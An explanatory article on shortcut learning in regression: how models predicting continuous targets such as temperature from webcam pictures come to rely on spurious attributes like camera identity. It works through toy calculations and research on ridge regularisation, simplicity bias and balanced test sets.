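# Shortcuts in regression: how features that predict a continuous target in training fail at deployment

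## What is a shortcut in a regression model?

A regression model predicts a number from an input, such as a person's age from a portrait or the air temperature from an outdoor webcam picture. If an incidental property of the input correlates with that number in the training data, the model may learn to rely on that property, and its predictions then become inaccurate when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call such a prediction rule a shortcut.

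The webcam task shows how this can happen. SkyFinder is a public collection of roughly 90,000 outdoor pictures from 53 webcams. In *Visual Weather Temperature Prediction*, Chu, Ho and Borji (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the temperature from a single picture, using about 35,000 SkyFinder pictures taken around 11 a.m. by 44 of the cameras. On pictures not used in training, the network's root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 4.28 °C.

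*Segmenting Sky Pixels in Images* (2017) notes that a camera had to stay in place for at least a year to enter the collection. Pictures from one camera therefore share a skyline and a set of rooftops, which identify the camera almost uniquely. Each camera site also has its own climate. Suppose one camera is on a mountain pass, with training pictures from days between −10 and 8 °C, and another is in a harbour, with training pictures from days between 15 and 32 °C. A model can do quite well on such data by recognising the site and predicting its usual temperature, with a small correction for snow or haze. If the pass later reaches 20 °C, a model that relies on the skyline may still predict 5 °C, even though the picture shows dry grass and strong sunlight.

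### Terms

A regression model predicts a number, the target *y*, from an input, *x*. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) calls a task classification if its possible answers can be listed, even in an endless list, and regression otherwise. The distinction is looser in practice. Chu and colleagues rounded the temperature to whole degrees and had their network choose among 70 classes, from −20 to 49 °C, but they scored the result in degrees like any other regression. The distance between answers is what counts here, since on a 20 °C day a prediction of 19 °C is nearly right and one of −5 °C is badly wrong.

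Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the true value. In regression it is usually the absolute difference or the squared difference. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference over a set of examples, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference. If a model misses four temperatures by 1, 1, 1 and 9 degrees, its MAE is 3 and its MSE is 21, because squaring gives the one large miss much more weight. The root mean squared error is the square root of the MSE, so it is in degrees again.

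The ERM formula does not specify which parts of the input the model should use. Core features are the parts whose relation to the target stays the same wherever the model is used. For example, snow on the ground means temperatures near or below freezing at any site. A spurious attribute, *a*, is a property of the example that is associated with the target in training but whose link to the target is unreliable at deployment. In the webcam task, it is the identity of the camera. In other tasks, it may be the country shown in a satellite image when the target is a poverty index, or the programming language when the target is a program's running time.

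*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which appear only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A dataset may contain several spurious correlations, and the trained model may use one of them or none. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an older and widely used description based on behaviour, in which shortcuts are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The two descriptions are compatible because a model that relies on a spurious attribute can score well on a benchmark as long as the attribute is related to the target in the same way as in the training data.

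### The formal condition

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, state the problem for regression under the name Deep Spurious Regression (DSR), where "deep" refers to deep neural networks. Their training data consist of triples $(x_i, y_i, a_i)$: an input, a real-valued target and an attribute. The attribute correlates with the target in training, and the following condition holds:

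$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid a) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid a)$$

In the webcam case, we can plot one histogram of the temperatures for a camera's training pictures and another for its test pictures. If the two histograms differ, the link between camera and temperature has shifted.

The inequality alone does not specify the new link between the attribute and the target. Xu and colleagues require a test set that is balanced over the whole range of the target and over all values of the attribute. With perfect balance, every camera has the same temperature histogram, so $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid a) = p_{\text{test}}(y)$, and knowing the camera no longer helps predict the temperature. A model then loses any accuracy it gained from the camera, and its remaining accuracy has to come from the core features.

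Xu and colleagues count examples by cutting the target range into intervals and pairing each interval with each attribute value. Each pair is called a cell, for instance 20 to 21 °C at the mountain pass. Their version of SkyFinder has 64,945 training pictures from 47 webcams, with temperatures from −27.2 to 50.0 °C and between 14 and 3,464 pictures per camera. A camera with 14 pictures can fill at most 14 cells, so with one-degree intervals most of its cells have no training examples. The definition still requires the model to predict well in those empty cells.

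Real collections can be balanced only roughly. If a camera never recorded a 40 °C day, the test set cannot include one from that camera. Xu and colleagues describe their SkyFinder test set only as more uniform than the training set. Synthetic images can be balanced exactly, because the experimenter can generate as many examples of each combination as needed.

### Spurious with respect to a particular use

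In statistics, "spurious" has an older meaning: a correlation without causation, due either to chance or to a third factor that affects both quantities. That meaning does not fit the problem of shortcuts very well. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tidal range and the peak brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. Yet a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do reasonably well for as long as the moon's cycle stayed the same.

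Bell and Wang also looked at how machine-learning researchers use the word, and found that very few of the 65 papers in their first round relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by its practical effects: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does social harm. Generalisation is the relevant test for the condition above. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) likewise treats reliance on a nuisance factor as a problem when the relation between that factor and the label varies across deployment environments.

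So the same attribute can be harmless in one deployment and harmful in another. Suppose a weather service wants to fill gaps in the thermometer records of the two invented sites. The pass will stay colder than the harbour, so the identity of the camera is good evidence of temperature, and a model that ignored it would lose accuracy without any benefit. Now suppose the camera on the pass ran only in winter while the archive was being collected, but the service wants readings all year round. In July the skyline of the pass no longer goes with low temperatures, and a model that relies on it will make errors of many degrees.

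The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations by their origin, and both of its types occur here. The correlation between the pass and cold weather is world-induced, meaning that it exists outside the dataset. The correlation created by the winter-only archive is sampling-induced, meaning that it comes from how people gathered the data. Sampling-induced correlations are more likely to fail, since deployment seldom reproduces the quirks of data collection, but a world-induced correlation also fails if someone uses the model on a different mountain with a similar outline and a milder climate.

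Published definitions differ on this point. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this would exclude the camera, which predicts temperature very well in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* seems right to object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, so a correlation's strength in the data cannot be the criterion.

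A balanced test set treats every link between attribute and target as unreliable, including links that would hold in ordinary use. For the weather service, whose sites do not change, a test on ordinary future pictures would be more informative. Xu and colleagues also study estimating age from faces, with ethnicity group as the attribute. A balanced test is easier to defend there, because few people would want an age estimate to depend on which age groups happened to be common among the portraits of one ethnicity.

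### Four neighbouring problems

An uneven distribution of the target is a different problem from a shortcut. If all cameras together recorded very few days above 35 °C, a model would have little to learn from at that end of the scale, whichever camera took the picture. This problem comes from the overall distribution $p(y)$, whereas a shortcut depends on the joint distribution of target and attribute. Either can occur without the other. If four cameras each cover a different quarter of the temperature range, with pictures spread evenly across the range, the overall distribution is flat but the shortcut is strong. If every camera has the same lopsided histogram, the camera carries no information about the temperature.

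Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes between training and use, while the distribution of the target for any given input stays the same. For example, a model may receive more foggy pictures in use than in training, while each foggy picture still implies the same temperatures. Tasche's definition covers both classification and regression. The boundary between covariate shift and shortcuts is not always clear. If a picture completely determined the temperature, the target given the input could not change, so a new link between cameras and temperatures would also be a covariate shift. But pictures seldom determine the temperature completely. Grey sky over wet asphalt may go with 6 °C or 16 °C, so the best guess in training depends on the camera, with the lower figure for the pass and the higher one for the harbour. When the link changes, the best guess for the same picture of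 the pass changes too, which covariate shift rules out.

Data leakage is a fault in how a model is built or evaluated. The model is trained on information that will be missing at prediction time, or on near-copies of the test examples. A shortcut can arise without such a fault. The skyline is still visible in every new picture, and only its relation to the temperature has changed. However, leakage can hide a shortcut. Chu and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing, and they mention no separation by camera, so most test pictures probably came from cameras and climates that were also in the training set. Their error of 4.28 °C is a fair estimate for further pictures from those cameras, but it gives little indication of how well the network would perform at a new site.

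In econometrics, "spurious regression" refers to a different problem. Two time series that both drift or trend, such as two prices in an economy with inflation, can show a strong and apparently significant linear relation although neither affects the other. The mistake is to infer from the fitted line that a relation exists, and it is a mistake even if nobody uses the line for prediction. With a shortcut, the relation in the training data may be real, and the harm comes from relying on it after it has changed.

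### Origins in classification

Most research on shortcuts has dealt with models that choose among categories. In the standard example, a classifier can sort pictures of birds by their background because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The formal definitions grew out of such cases. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines a spurious correlation as an association between a class label and an attribute, and groups examples by their combination of the two. *UNMASK* (August 2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also takes the label from a fixed list of $K$ classes. It counts a label and an attribute value as spuriously correlated whenever the label's frequency given that value differs from its overall frequency. A continuous target such as temperature has no list of classes, so someone has to choose how to divide it into intervals before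 applying these definitions.

In June 2026, Xu and colleagues presented shortcuts in models with continuous targets as a separate problem, with its own benchmark. Earlier papers on regression had already touched on the problem, including in experiments with coloured, rotated images, so their claim that existing work had dealt only with classification is somewhat overstated.

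## Why does training adopt the shortcut, and how large can the error become?

ERM lowers the average training loss using any input feature that helps. If a spurious attribute carries information about the target that the core features lack, the model with the lowest training loss will give the attribute some weight. A two-feature model is enough to show how large that weight is and how much error it causes at deployment.

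### An example with two features

The example is invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. Let the target $y$ be the temperature in a webcam picture, measured from its mean in units of its standard deviation, so that $y$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature $x$ is a rough reading of the temperature from the scenery, such as snow or dry grass. The attribute $s$ is the colour tint of the camera, and in training the warm sites mostly have cameras with a reddish tint. In symbols,

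$$x = y + e, \qquad s = r\,y + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;u$$

where $e$ and $u$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The square root keeps the variance of $s$ at 1, so $r$ is simply the correlation between tint and temperature. In training, $r = 0.9$.

A linear model predicts $w_x x + w_s s$. Multiplying out the square gives its mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = 1 + 2w_x^2 + w_s^2 - 2w_x - 2r\,w_s + 2r\,w_x w_s$$

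The MSE is lowest where its derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, which means $2w_x + r\,w_s = 1$ and $r\,w_x + w_s = r$. The solution is

$$w_x = \frac{1-r^2}{2-r^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{r}{2-r^2}$$

For $r = 0.9$, the weights are 0.16 on the scenery and 0.76 on the tint, and the training MSE is 0.16. Always predicting the mean temperature gives an MSE of 1.00. A model that uses only the scenery, $x$, gives it a weight of 0.50 and has an MSE of 0.50. Adding the tint reduces that error by about two thirds.

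### The error after the link changes

Now keep the weights fixed and let the correlation between tint and temperature change to a new value $r'$. The test error is a straight line in $r'$:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{test}} = 1.30 - 1.27\,r'$$

The table also gives the root mean squared error in degrees, on the assumption that one standard deviation of temperature is 10 °C.

| Tint at deployment | MSE | Root MSE |
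|---|---|---|
| $r' = 0.9$, as in training | 0.16 | 4.0 °C |
| $r' = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 8.2 °C |
| $r' = 0$ | 1.30 | 11.4 °C |
| $r' = -0.9$ | 2.45 | 15.6 °C |
| $r' = 0$, mean tint up by 5 standard deviations | 15.6 | 39.5 °C |

The model that uses only $x$ has an MSE of 0.50 (7.1 °C) in every row because the relation between scenery and temperature does not change. The row with $r' = 0$ represents a balanced test set.

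At $r' = 0$ the error of 1.30 has two parts. The tint is now noise with a weight of 0.76, which contributes 0.57. The other 0.73 comes from the scenery, whose weight of 0.16 is much too small for a model that has to rely on $x$. Deleting the tint from the input without refitting the model would remove the first part and leave an MSE of 0.73, still well above the 0.50 that the scenery could give with the right weight.

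The errors are also unevenly spread. For a camera with tint $s$, the usual temperature in training was $0.9s$, and the average miss at deployment is

$$y - \text{average prediction} = 0.84\,(y - 0.9\,s)$$

The model's prediction therefore moves only 16% of the way from the temperature that usually goes with the tint to the true temperature. If a picture comes from a day 20 °C warmer than its tint suggests, the prediction is on average about 17 °C too low. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a neural network that estimated the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. In training, each background colour mostly appeared with one range of angles, and the test error changed smoothly with the distance from that range.

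### What "catastrophic" means

Xu and colleagues warn that regression on shortcuts "may fail catastrophically" at test time. A natural threshold for "catastrophically" is doing worse than always predicting the training mean. In the example, that prediction has an MSE of 1.00, and the model's error exceeds it once $r'$ falls below 0.24. The model can therefore cross the threshold when the link between tint and temperature has only weakened, without vanishing or reversing.

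As long as the tint keeps its mean and variance, the MSE cannot exceed 2.57, its value at $r' = -1$. A change in the mean has no such ceiling. Suppose the operator replaces all the cameras with a make whose tint is redder by $\delta$ standard deviations, and the new tint is unrelated to temperature. Every prediction then rises by $0.76\,\delta$, and

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{test}} = 1.30 + 0.57\,\delta^2$$

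With $\delta = 5$, the predictions are on average 38 °C too high and the MSE is about 15.6. Doubling the shift raises the MSE to about 58. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, but least-squares training sets no upper limit on a regression model's error. In a real system, the programmer may limit the error by clipping the output to plausible temperatures, and the equipment limits how red a pixel can be.

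### Why ERM is right by its own criterion

ERM is meant to achieve a low average loss on data like the training data, and the weight of 0.76 is exactly right for that purpose. With squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of $y$ given everything the model can observe. In this example that average is the linear formula above, so no other function of $x$ and $s$ does better on the training distribution. More training data of the same kind brings the weights closer to 0.16 and 0.76, not to 0.50 and 0.

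The calculation also treats the two features alike. It uses their variances and correlations, which aren't enough to tell that the scenery is the feature that will stay reliable. Learning this requires information from outside the training set or data in which the link varies.

How much weight the tint receives depends on how much the scenery leaves open. If the noise in $x$ has variance $v$ instead of 1, the weight on the tint becomes

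$$w_s = \frac{r\,v}{1 + v - r^2}$$

At $v = 0.1$ this is 0.31, at $v = 0.01$ it is about 0.05, and with no noise it is zero, because the attribute adds no information when the core feature determines the target exactly. In outdoor pictures, the core feature is far from determining the target exactly.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as data compression. In their account an idealised learner picks the model $p$ with the shortest total description:

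$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits needed per example because the model predicts imperfectly. When there are few examples, the first term dominates, so training selects a simple model, which may be a crude shortcut. As $N$ grows, the second term comes to dominate, and training selects the most predictive model available, even if it is complicated or its accuracy depends on cues that hold only in the training environments.

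More data can therefore help or harm. If the core features are complicated but predict better than the shortcut, the learner switches to them once the training set is large enough for their accuracy to outweigh their complexity. With still more data, it may also adopt a complicated cue that improves on the core features. Marty and colleagues describe a range of dataset sizes between these two points in which the learner prefers the robust model. They tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks, where the task was to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and report that neural networks switched features in the predicted order.

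The webcam example belongs to the second case. Using the tint as well as the scenery saves about 0.82 bits per picture, half the base-2 logarithm of 0.50/0.16. If describing how to read the tint took 1,000 bits, the savings would exceed that after roughly 1,200 pictures.

### When the attribute adds no information

In the cases so far, the model gave the attribute weight because it supplied information the core feature lacked. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the target depends only on the core features and on noise unrelated to any input. The spurious features then add no information once the core features are known, but a model may still come to rely on them.

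Their inputs consist of a core part $x$ and a spurious part $s$, each now a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixels of a boat and the pixels of the water behind it. To measure reliance they replace the core part of an example with that of an unrelated one, $\tilde{x}$, keep the spurious part, and ask whether the output still varies with the original target:

$$C = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\; y\big)$$

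In the boat example, this means putting a truck in front of the water and checking whether the output still leans towards "boat". A model that does not use $s$ has $C = 0$. For the two-feature model above, $C$ is the weight on the tint times its correlation with temperature, which is 0.68.

The measure also limits how well a model can do when the link disappears. If the model's outputs and the noise-free target both have mean 0 and variance 1, the MSE on examples with unrelated core and spurious parts is at least

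$$2 - 2\sqrt{1 - C^2}$$

A reliance of 0.6 guarantees an error of at least 0.4, and a reliance of 0.8 guarantees at least 0.8.

Most of the theory rests on fairly strict assumptions. The inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, no direction in the data has vanishing or exploding variance, and the target is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. The main formula also assumes that the number of examples $n$ grows in proportion to the number of features. An appendix relaxes normality to a wider class of distributions with thin tails, but adds a technical condition on the true weights.

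#### Ridge regularisation

Under these assumptions, plain least squares gives the shortcut features $s$ zero weight on average, provided there are enough examples to determine the weights. This is because the true weights on $s$ are zero, and the estimated weights differ from the true ones only through noise in the targets. In any one training set the estimated weights on $s$ can differ from zero, but they become small when examples greatly outnumber features.

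Ridge regularisation, a common technique for keeping the weights from fitting noise, can make training use the tint even when the tint adds no information. It adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Suppose we remove the noise from the scenery in the two-feature example, so that $x = y$, and keep the correlation of 0.9. A weight of 1 on $x$ then gives perfect predictions, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it incurs a penalty of 0.1. Weights of 0.725 on the scenery and 0.225 on the tint predict almost as well, and their loss and penalty total 0.0725, because squaring favours several moderate weights over one large one. Training with ridge therefore splits the weight between the two features.

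Reliance first rises with the penalty, then falls. In this noise-free version, $C$ is 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.1$, peaks at 0.28 near $\lambda = 0.44$, and falls to 0.07 at $\lambda = 10$, where the penalty has shrunk all the weights and the predictions stay close to the mean. Bombari and Mondelli found the same rise and fall in simulations with 400 core and 400 spurious features, and on images of coloured digits.

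For large $n$ and $d$ they prove that the reliance of ridge regression is close to a fixed value:

$$C(\lambda) \approx \theta^{*\top}\,\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P_s\,\Sigma\,\theta^*$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the features, $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious features. The effective penalty $\tau$ is somewhat larger than $\lambda$ because the training set is finite. The formula multiplies the weight that ridge gives each spurious feature by that feature's covariance with the target, then sums the products.

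#### Simple features

Bombari and Mondelli use this formula to explain what makes a spurious feature easy to learn. An upper bound on the reliance rises with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $s$, which is the variance along the direction in which the spurious features vary most. For example, the pixels of blue water behind a boat mostly change together, so a single direction describes much of the background, and the model can exploit it with a small weight on each pixel. The bound also rises as the core features determine more of $s$, because the model can more easily split weight between the core features and a close substitute.

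The paper tests the effect of simplicity using 10,000 small photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 collection, with the central square treated as the core part. Random noise added to the border broke up its regular patterns. The more regular the border remained, the more the fitted model relied on it. The labels were two categories coded as numbers, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics of regression but does not test a continuous target.

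#### Many parameters

When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer neural network on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, it relied on the spurious part even with almost no ridge penalty. So removing the penalty does not protect a neural network from the shortcut as it does plain least squares.

Their explanation uses a simplified network called a random features model. The first layer multiplies the input by fixed random numbers and applies a nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the final layer. If this model has many more parameters than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

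$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function and $\tilde{\mu}^2$ its nonlinear part. The first term stays positive when $\lambda = 0$. A very wide model thus behaves as if someone had added a ridge penalty, and the penalty spreads weight to the shortcut. With $d = 400$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the common tanh function gives a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on $s$, while a nearly linear function gives about 0.005 and almost none.

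The theorem shows that having many parameters can make a model rely on a shortcut even when the attribute adds no information and there is no explicit regularisation. It cannot describe how an ordinary network forms internal features, because training does not change this model's first layer.

#### The conflict with ordinary accuracy

Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this procedure favours the shortcut. Raising $\lambda$ slightly from zero lowers the error on new data from the training distribution, because it makes the weights less sensitive to noise, but it also increases the reliance on $s$. The $\lambda$ with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where this reliance is positive and still increases with $\lambda$.

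Beyond the general assumptions, the proof requires that the core features be uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. The training set must also be large enough relative to the number of features, by a margin that depends on the covariances and the noise in the targets. Simulations and the coloured digits show the same pattern. Regularisation contributes to the problem here, though other forms of it may help remedy it.

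### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones would fit equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that isolates this effect. Each input joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class perfectly, so neither has a statistical advantage. Yet the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this.

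Networks prefer shortcuts partly because they learn some features before others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network in which the true label depends on whether two inputs are equal, while a third input usually matches the label on its own. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training in small steps on batches of examples, learns the third input first and at an exponential rate. Once the network uses that input to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to further updates, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it.

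The theorem requires the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink to zero. When that share is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut. Squared error might produce a similar slowdown, because its updates shrink with the remaining error, but their proof covers only classification with logistic loss.

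How simple a feature is to learn also depends on the strength of the features it competes with. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that a small linear model with two features learns the examples that contradict the shortcut differently once the shortcut's strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the strength of the core feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) varied the brightness of a spurious pixel in pictures of digits and compared SGD with Muon, a newer training method that learns several features at about the same pace. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A bias towards simple functions can therefore protect a model when the core feature is the easier one to learn.

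### Attraction, adoption and failure

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: training pulls a model towards the shortcut, the model comes to depend on it, and the model fails at deployment. The paper studies a classifier in a setting small enough for exact formulas. The label, the core signal and the shortcut each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the core signal and the shortcut. Training uses logistic loss with a ridge penalty.

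When the core signal always equals the label, any positive correlation between the shortcut and the label leads the classifier to give the shortcut some weight, but it always gives the core signal more. If the core signal has weight 2 and the shortcut has weight 1, for example, the weighted sum always has the sign of the core signal, so the classifier makes no errors even if the correlation reverses.

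A classifier can adopt the shortcut when the core signal is noisy. Let $\gamma$ be the core signal's correlation with the label in training and $\rho_{\text{train}}$ the shortcut's. The classifier switches completely to the shortcut when $\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$. If the shortcut's correlation at deployment is $\rho_{\text{test}}$, the classifier does worse than one based on the core signal only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$, and worse than guessing only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < 0$. Li illustrates this with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$. By the formulas, the shortcut rule has an error rate of 65% if its correlation changes to $-0.30$, but only 15% if it falls to 0.70, which is better than the core signal's 22.5%.

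Li warns against applying the formulas outside the binary setting. In regression, the distinction between attraction and adoption largely disappears, because any weight on the shortcut changes the predicted number. A sign-type rule can carry a small weight on the shortcut without changing any prediction. In the two-feature example, the weight on the tint grows smoothly with the training correlation, from 0.05 at $r = 0.1$ to 0.29 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $r = 0.9$. A weak correlation in training therefore limits the later error. When the correlation changes to $-0.9$, a model trained at $r = 0.3$ has an MSE of 0.67, compared with 2.45 for the model trained at $r = 0.9$.

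The distinction between adopting a shortcut and failing because of it still applies. If the correlation between tint and temperature drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the MSE of the model that uses both features rises from 0.16 to 0.41, which is still better than the 0.50 of a model that uses only the scenery. Using the shortcut is worse than using the scenery alone only when the correlation falls below about 0.63.

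## How does the problem differ from classification?

The labels in a classification dataset divide it into groups, and an attribute such as background divides it further. In Waterbirds, a standard example, two types of bird and two types of background give four groups. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are therefore the minority groups, and a classifier that relies on the background does badly on both. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) aims to maximise worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier predicts least well.

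Classification still requires someone to choose an attribute, but regression also requires someone to choose how to divide the target. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) tested the choice of attribute on a task of recognising blond hair in portraits, where the person's sex was the spurious attribute. Training for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ERM. The researchers then replaced sex with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. With the resulting 64 groups, the method reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four, so it kept most of the gain despite the imperfect choice of attributes.

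### Cutting the target into intervals

Xu and colleagues use cells that pair an attribute value with an interval of the target, so the cells depend on the interval's width. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) sets the width to the smallest difference of interest, such as one year for age or 0.1 metres for the distance to an object. This is a sensible rule for reporting errors, but the width also affects which group counts as the worst.

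Suppose a model has the following mean absolute errors, in degrees, on pictures from the two invented cameras from earlier, one on a mountain pass and one in a harbour. Every cell has the same number of test pictures.

| Camera | 0–10 °C | 10–20 °C | 20–30 °C | 30–40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Harbour | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With intervals of 10 °C, the worst group is the harbour on its coldest days, with an error of 14. With intervals of 20 °C, the pass has an error of 3 on cold days and 10 on warm days, and the harbour has 9 on cold days and 2 on warm days, so the worst group is the pass on warm days. The predictions are the same in both cases, but a training method that puts extra weight on the worst group would emphasise cold pictures of the harbour with the narrow intervals and warm pictures of the pass with the wide ones.

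Wide intervals can also hide a shortcut. Suppose both cameras have 100 training pictures between 10 and 20 °C, but those from the pass are spread evenly between 10 and 15 °C and those from the harbour between 15 and 20 °C. The counts are balanced, but a model can still reduce its error by recognising the camera. Predicting 12.5 °C for the pass and 17.5 °C for the harbour gives a mean absolute error of 1.25 °C, compared with 2.5 °C for predicting 15 °C for both. This cannot happen in Waterbirds, because all the pictures in a group have the same label.

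Narrow intervals leave less room for such a link, but they also leave few pictures in each cell. In Xu and colleagues' results on UTKFace, a collection of portraits labelled with age, the worst cell with no training examples had a mean absolute error of 73.56 years under ERM. The geometric mean of the errors in the worst such cell was also 73.56. The two means are equal only if all the errors are equal, so the cell almost certainly contains a single test portrait. The corresponding figures for SkyFinder are also identical, at 29.78 °C. A worst-group error of this kind is the model's error on one difficult, or possibly mislabelled, picture.

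The width also affects how much training data a cell appears to have. On their real datasets, Xu and colleagues describe a cell as many-shot if it has more than 100 training examples, medium-shot if it has 20 to 100, few-shot if it has 1 to 19, and zero-shot if it has none. Halving the intervals can split a many-shot cell with 150 examples into two medium-shot cells with 75 each.

### Nearby targets inform each other

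Continuous targets are ordered, so a model that has seen many portraits of people aged 39 and 41 has learned a good deal about the age of 40. Class labels generally have no such order, so many pictures of apples and bicycles do not help a classifier recognise a camel, even if the camel's class number lies between theirs.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with CIFAR-100, a collection of images of 100 classes of objects, and IMDB-WIKI, a set of portraits that they restricted to ages 0 to 99. They removed images until both collections had the same uneven distribution over their 100 values, trained the same type of network on each, and tested it on balanced data. In CIFAR-100, classes with fewer training images had higher errors, with a correlation of −0.76 between error and number of images. For age, the correlation was only −0.47, and the error changed more smoothly from one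 value to the next. The correlation strengthened to −0.83 when they replaced each age's count with a weighted average that included neighbouring ages. A model's effective amount of data for an age therefore also depends on the data for nearby ages.

A network can also share features between the wrong ages. In the same study, the network's internal features for age 30 were very similar to those for ages 25 to 35, as expected, but they were also more similar to those for age 1 than to those for age 17. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of portraits of young children.

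Their experiment used an uneven target distribution, with no spurious attribute. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for shortcuts, using handwritten digits on red, blue or green backgrounds. The classifier had to name the digit, from 1 to 9, and the regression model had to estimate the angle of a rotated digit 2. In training, each colour appeared mostly with one part of the target range, and the distribution for each colour was the same in both tasks. The test sets covered all combinations of colour and target equally. The classifier's failures were nearly binary, with no clear difference between digits just outside the usual set for their background and digits far outside it. In regression, the error grew gradually with the distance between the true angle and the colour's usual range.

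Xu and colleagues conclude that nearby target values carry useful information for each other. The gradual errors are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because a model that used only the colour would produce them too. If it predicted 30° for every red picture, its error would be 20° at a true angle of 50° and 70° at 100°. If the model also used information from nearby angles, its errors would grow more slowly than this.

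The comparison is also a single synthetic experiment, and the two tasks differ in more than the type of target. A digit rotated by 40° looks like something between the same digit at 30° and at 50°, but the shape of a 4 is not halfway between a 3 and a 5. A stricter test would use the same rotated pictures for both tasks and divide the angles into nine classes for the classifier. The classifier would probably confuse neighbouring classes more often than distant ones. If so, the ordering of the targets matters more than whether the model outputs a class or a number.

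### Cells without training examples

Classification data can also lack some combinations of attribute and target, though Xu and colleagues list such gaps among the features that set regression apart. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a classifier with two labels and two attribute values whose training data lack two of the four groups. Under ERM, the missing groups normally have the highest error. That error rises as the classifier's weights align with the spurious features and falls as they align with the core features.

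Regression datasets typically have many more gaps than classification datasets. The SkyFinder temperatures span about 78 °C, so one-degree intervals and 47 cameras give nearly 3,700 combinations of temperature and camera. The cameras with few pictures have none at most temperatures.

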